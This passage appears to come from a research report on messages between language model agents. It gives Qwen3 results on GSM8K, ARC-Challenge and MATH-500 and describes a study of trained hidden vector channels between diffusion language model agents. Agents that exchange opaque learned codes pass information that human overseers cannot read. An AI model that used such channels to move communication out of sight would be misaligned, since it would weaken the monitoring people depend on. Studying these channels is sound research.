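The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of the message having the right content. The table gives both effects in percentage points for two sizes of Qwen3 on school arithmetic (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

| Test and model | Questions | Total effect | Message about another question | Added by the right content |
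|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The largest gains were on MATH-500, but more than half of each remained when the message was about another problem. Only the smaller model clearly benefited from the right content, on GSM8K and MATH-500. The samples are small, and the MATH-500 results come from a single run for each model, so the differences between models are uncertain. Still, the decomposition shows that a total effect near zero can result from two opposite effects that nearly cancel, as it did for the smaller model on GSM8K.

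In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) found much stronger effects of message content when they trained a channel for each task. Diffusion language models start with masked text and revise it repeatedly. The sender compressed its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and a trained module fed them to the receiver, while the language models themselves did not change.

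In one task, the first agent knew which of ten slots to look up, and the second had the table of codes. The first had to request the code and give it as the answer. In another, each agent had one of two facts relevant to a science question with eight possible answers. A simpler task split short chains of facts between two agents. The table shows the receiver's accuracy.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
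|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Code lookup | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

When the experimenters changed a code in the second agent's table, the first agent gave the new code every time. This is direct evidence of positive listening, because nothing else in the first agent's input had changed.

The timing of the exchanges also mattered. On the science questions, one exchange just before the answer gave 87.8%, better than four exchanges along the way. In the lookup task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8%, because the second agent had to receive the request before it could find the code.

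The science questions also come closest to a test of misinterpretation. When the receiver was given a message written for another question, its accuracy was about 26 points lower than with no message. It had the question and all the options, but it didn't detect the mismatch. Training may be part of the reason, because it favoured messages that preserved the letter of the answer. A message written for another question would then point to a wrong option.

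In both studies, the replacement messages came from the receiver's usual sender, in the code the receiver had learned. A test of silent misreading would change the code, for example by connecting the receiver to a sender whose module was trained in a separate run. The closest evidence comes from Gazzaev and colleagues, who found no detectable benefit when they reused a channel on a different kind of task without retraining it.
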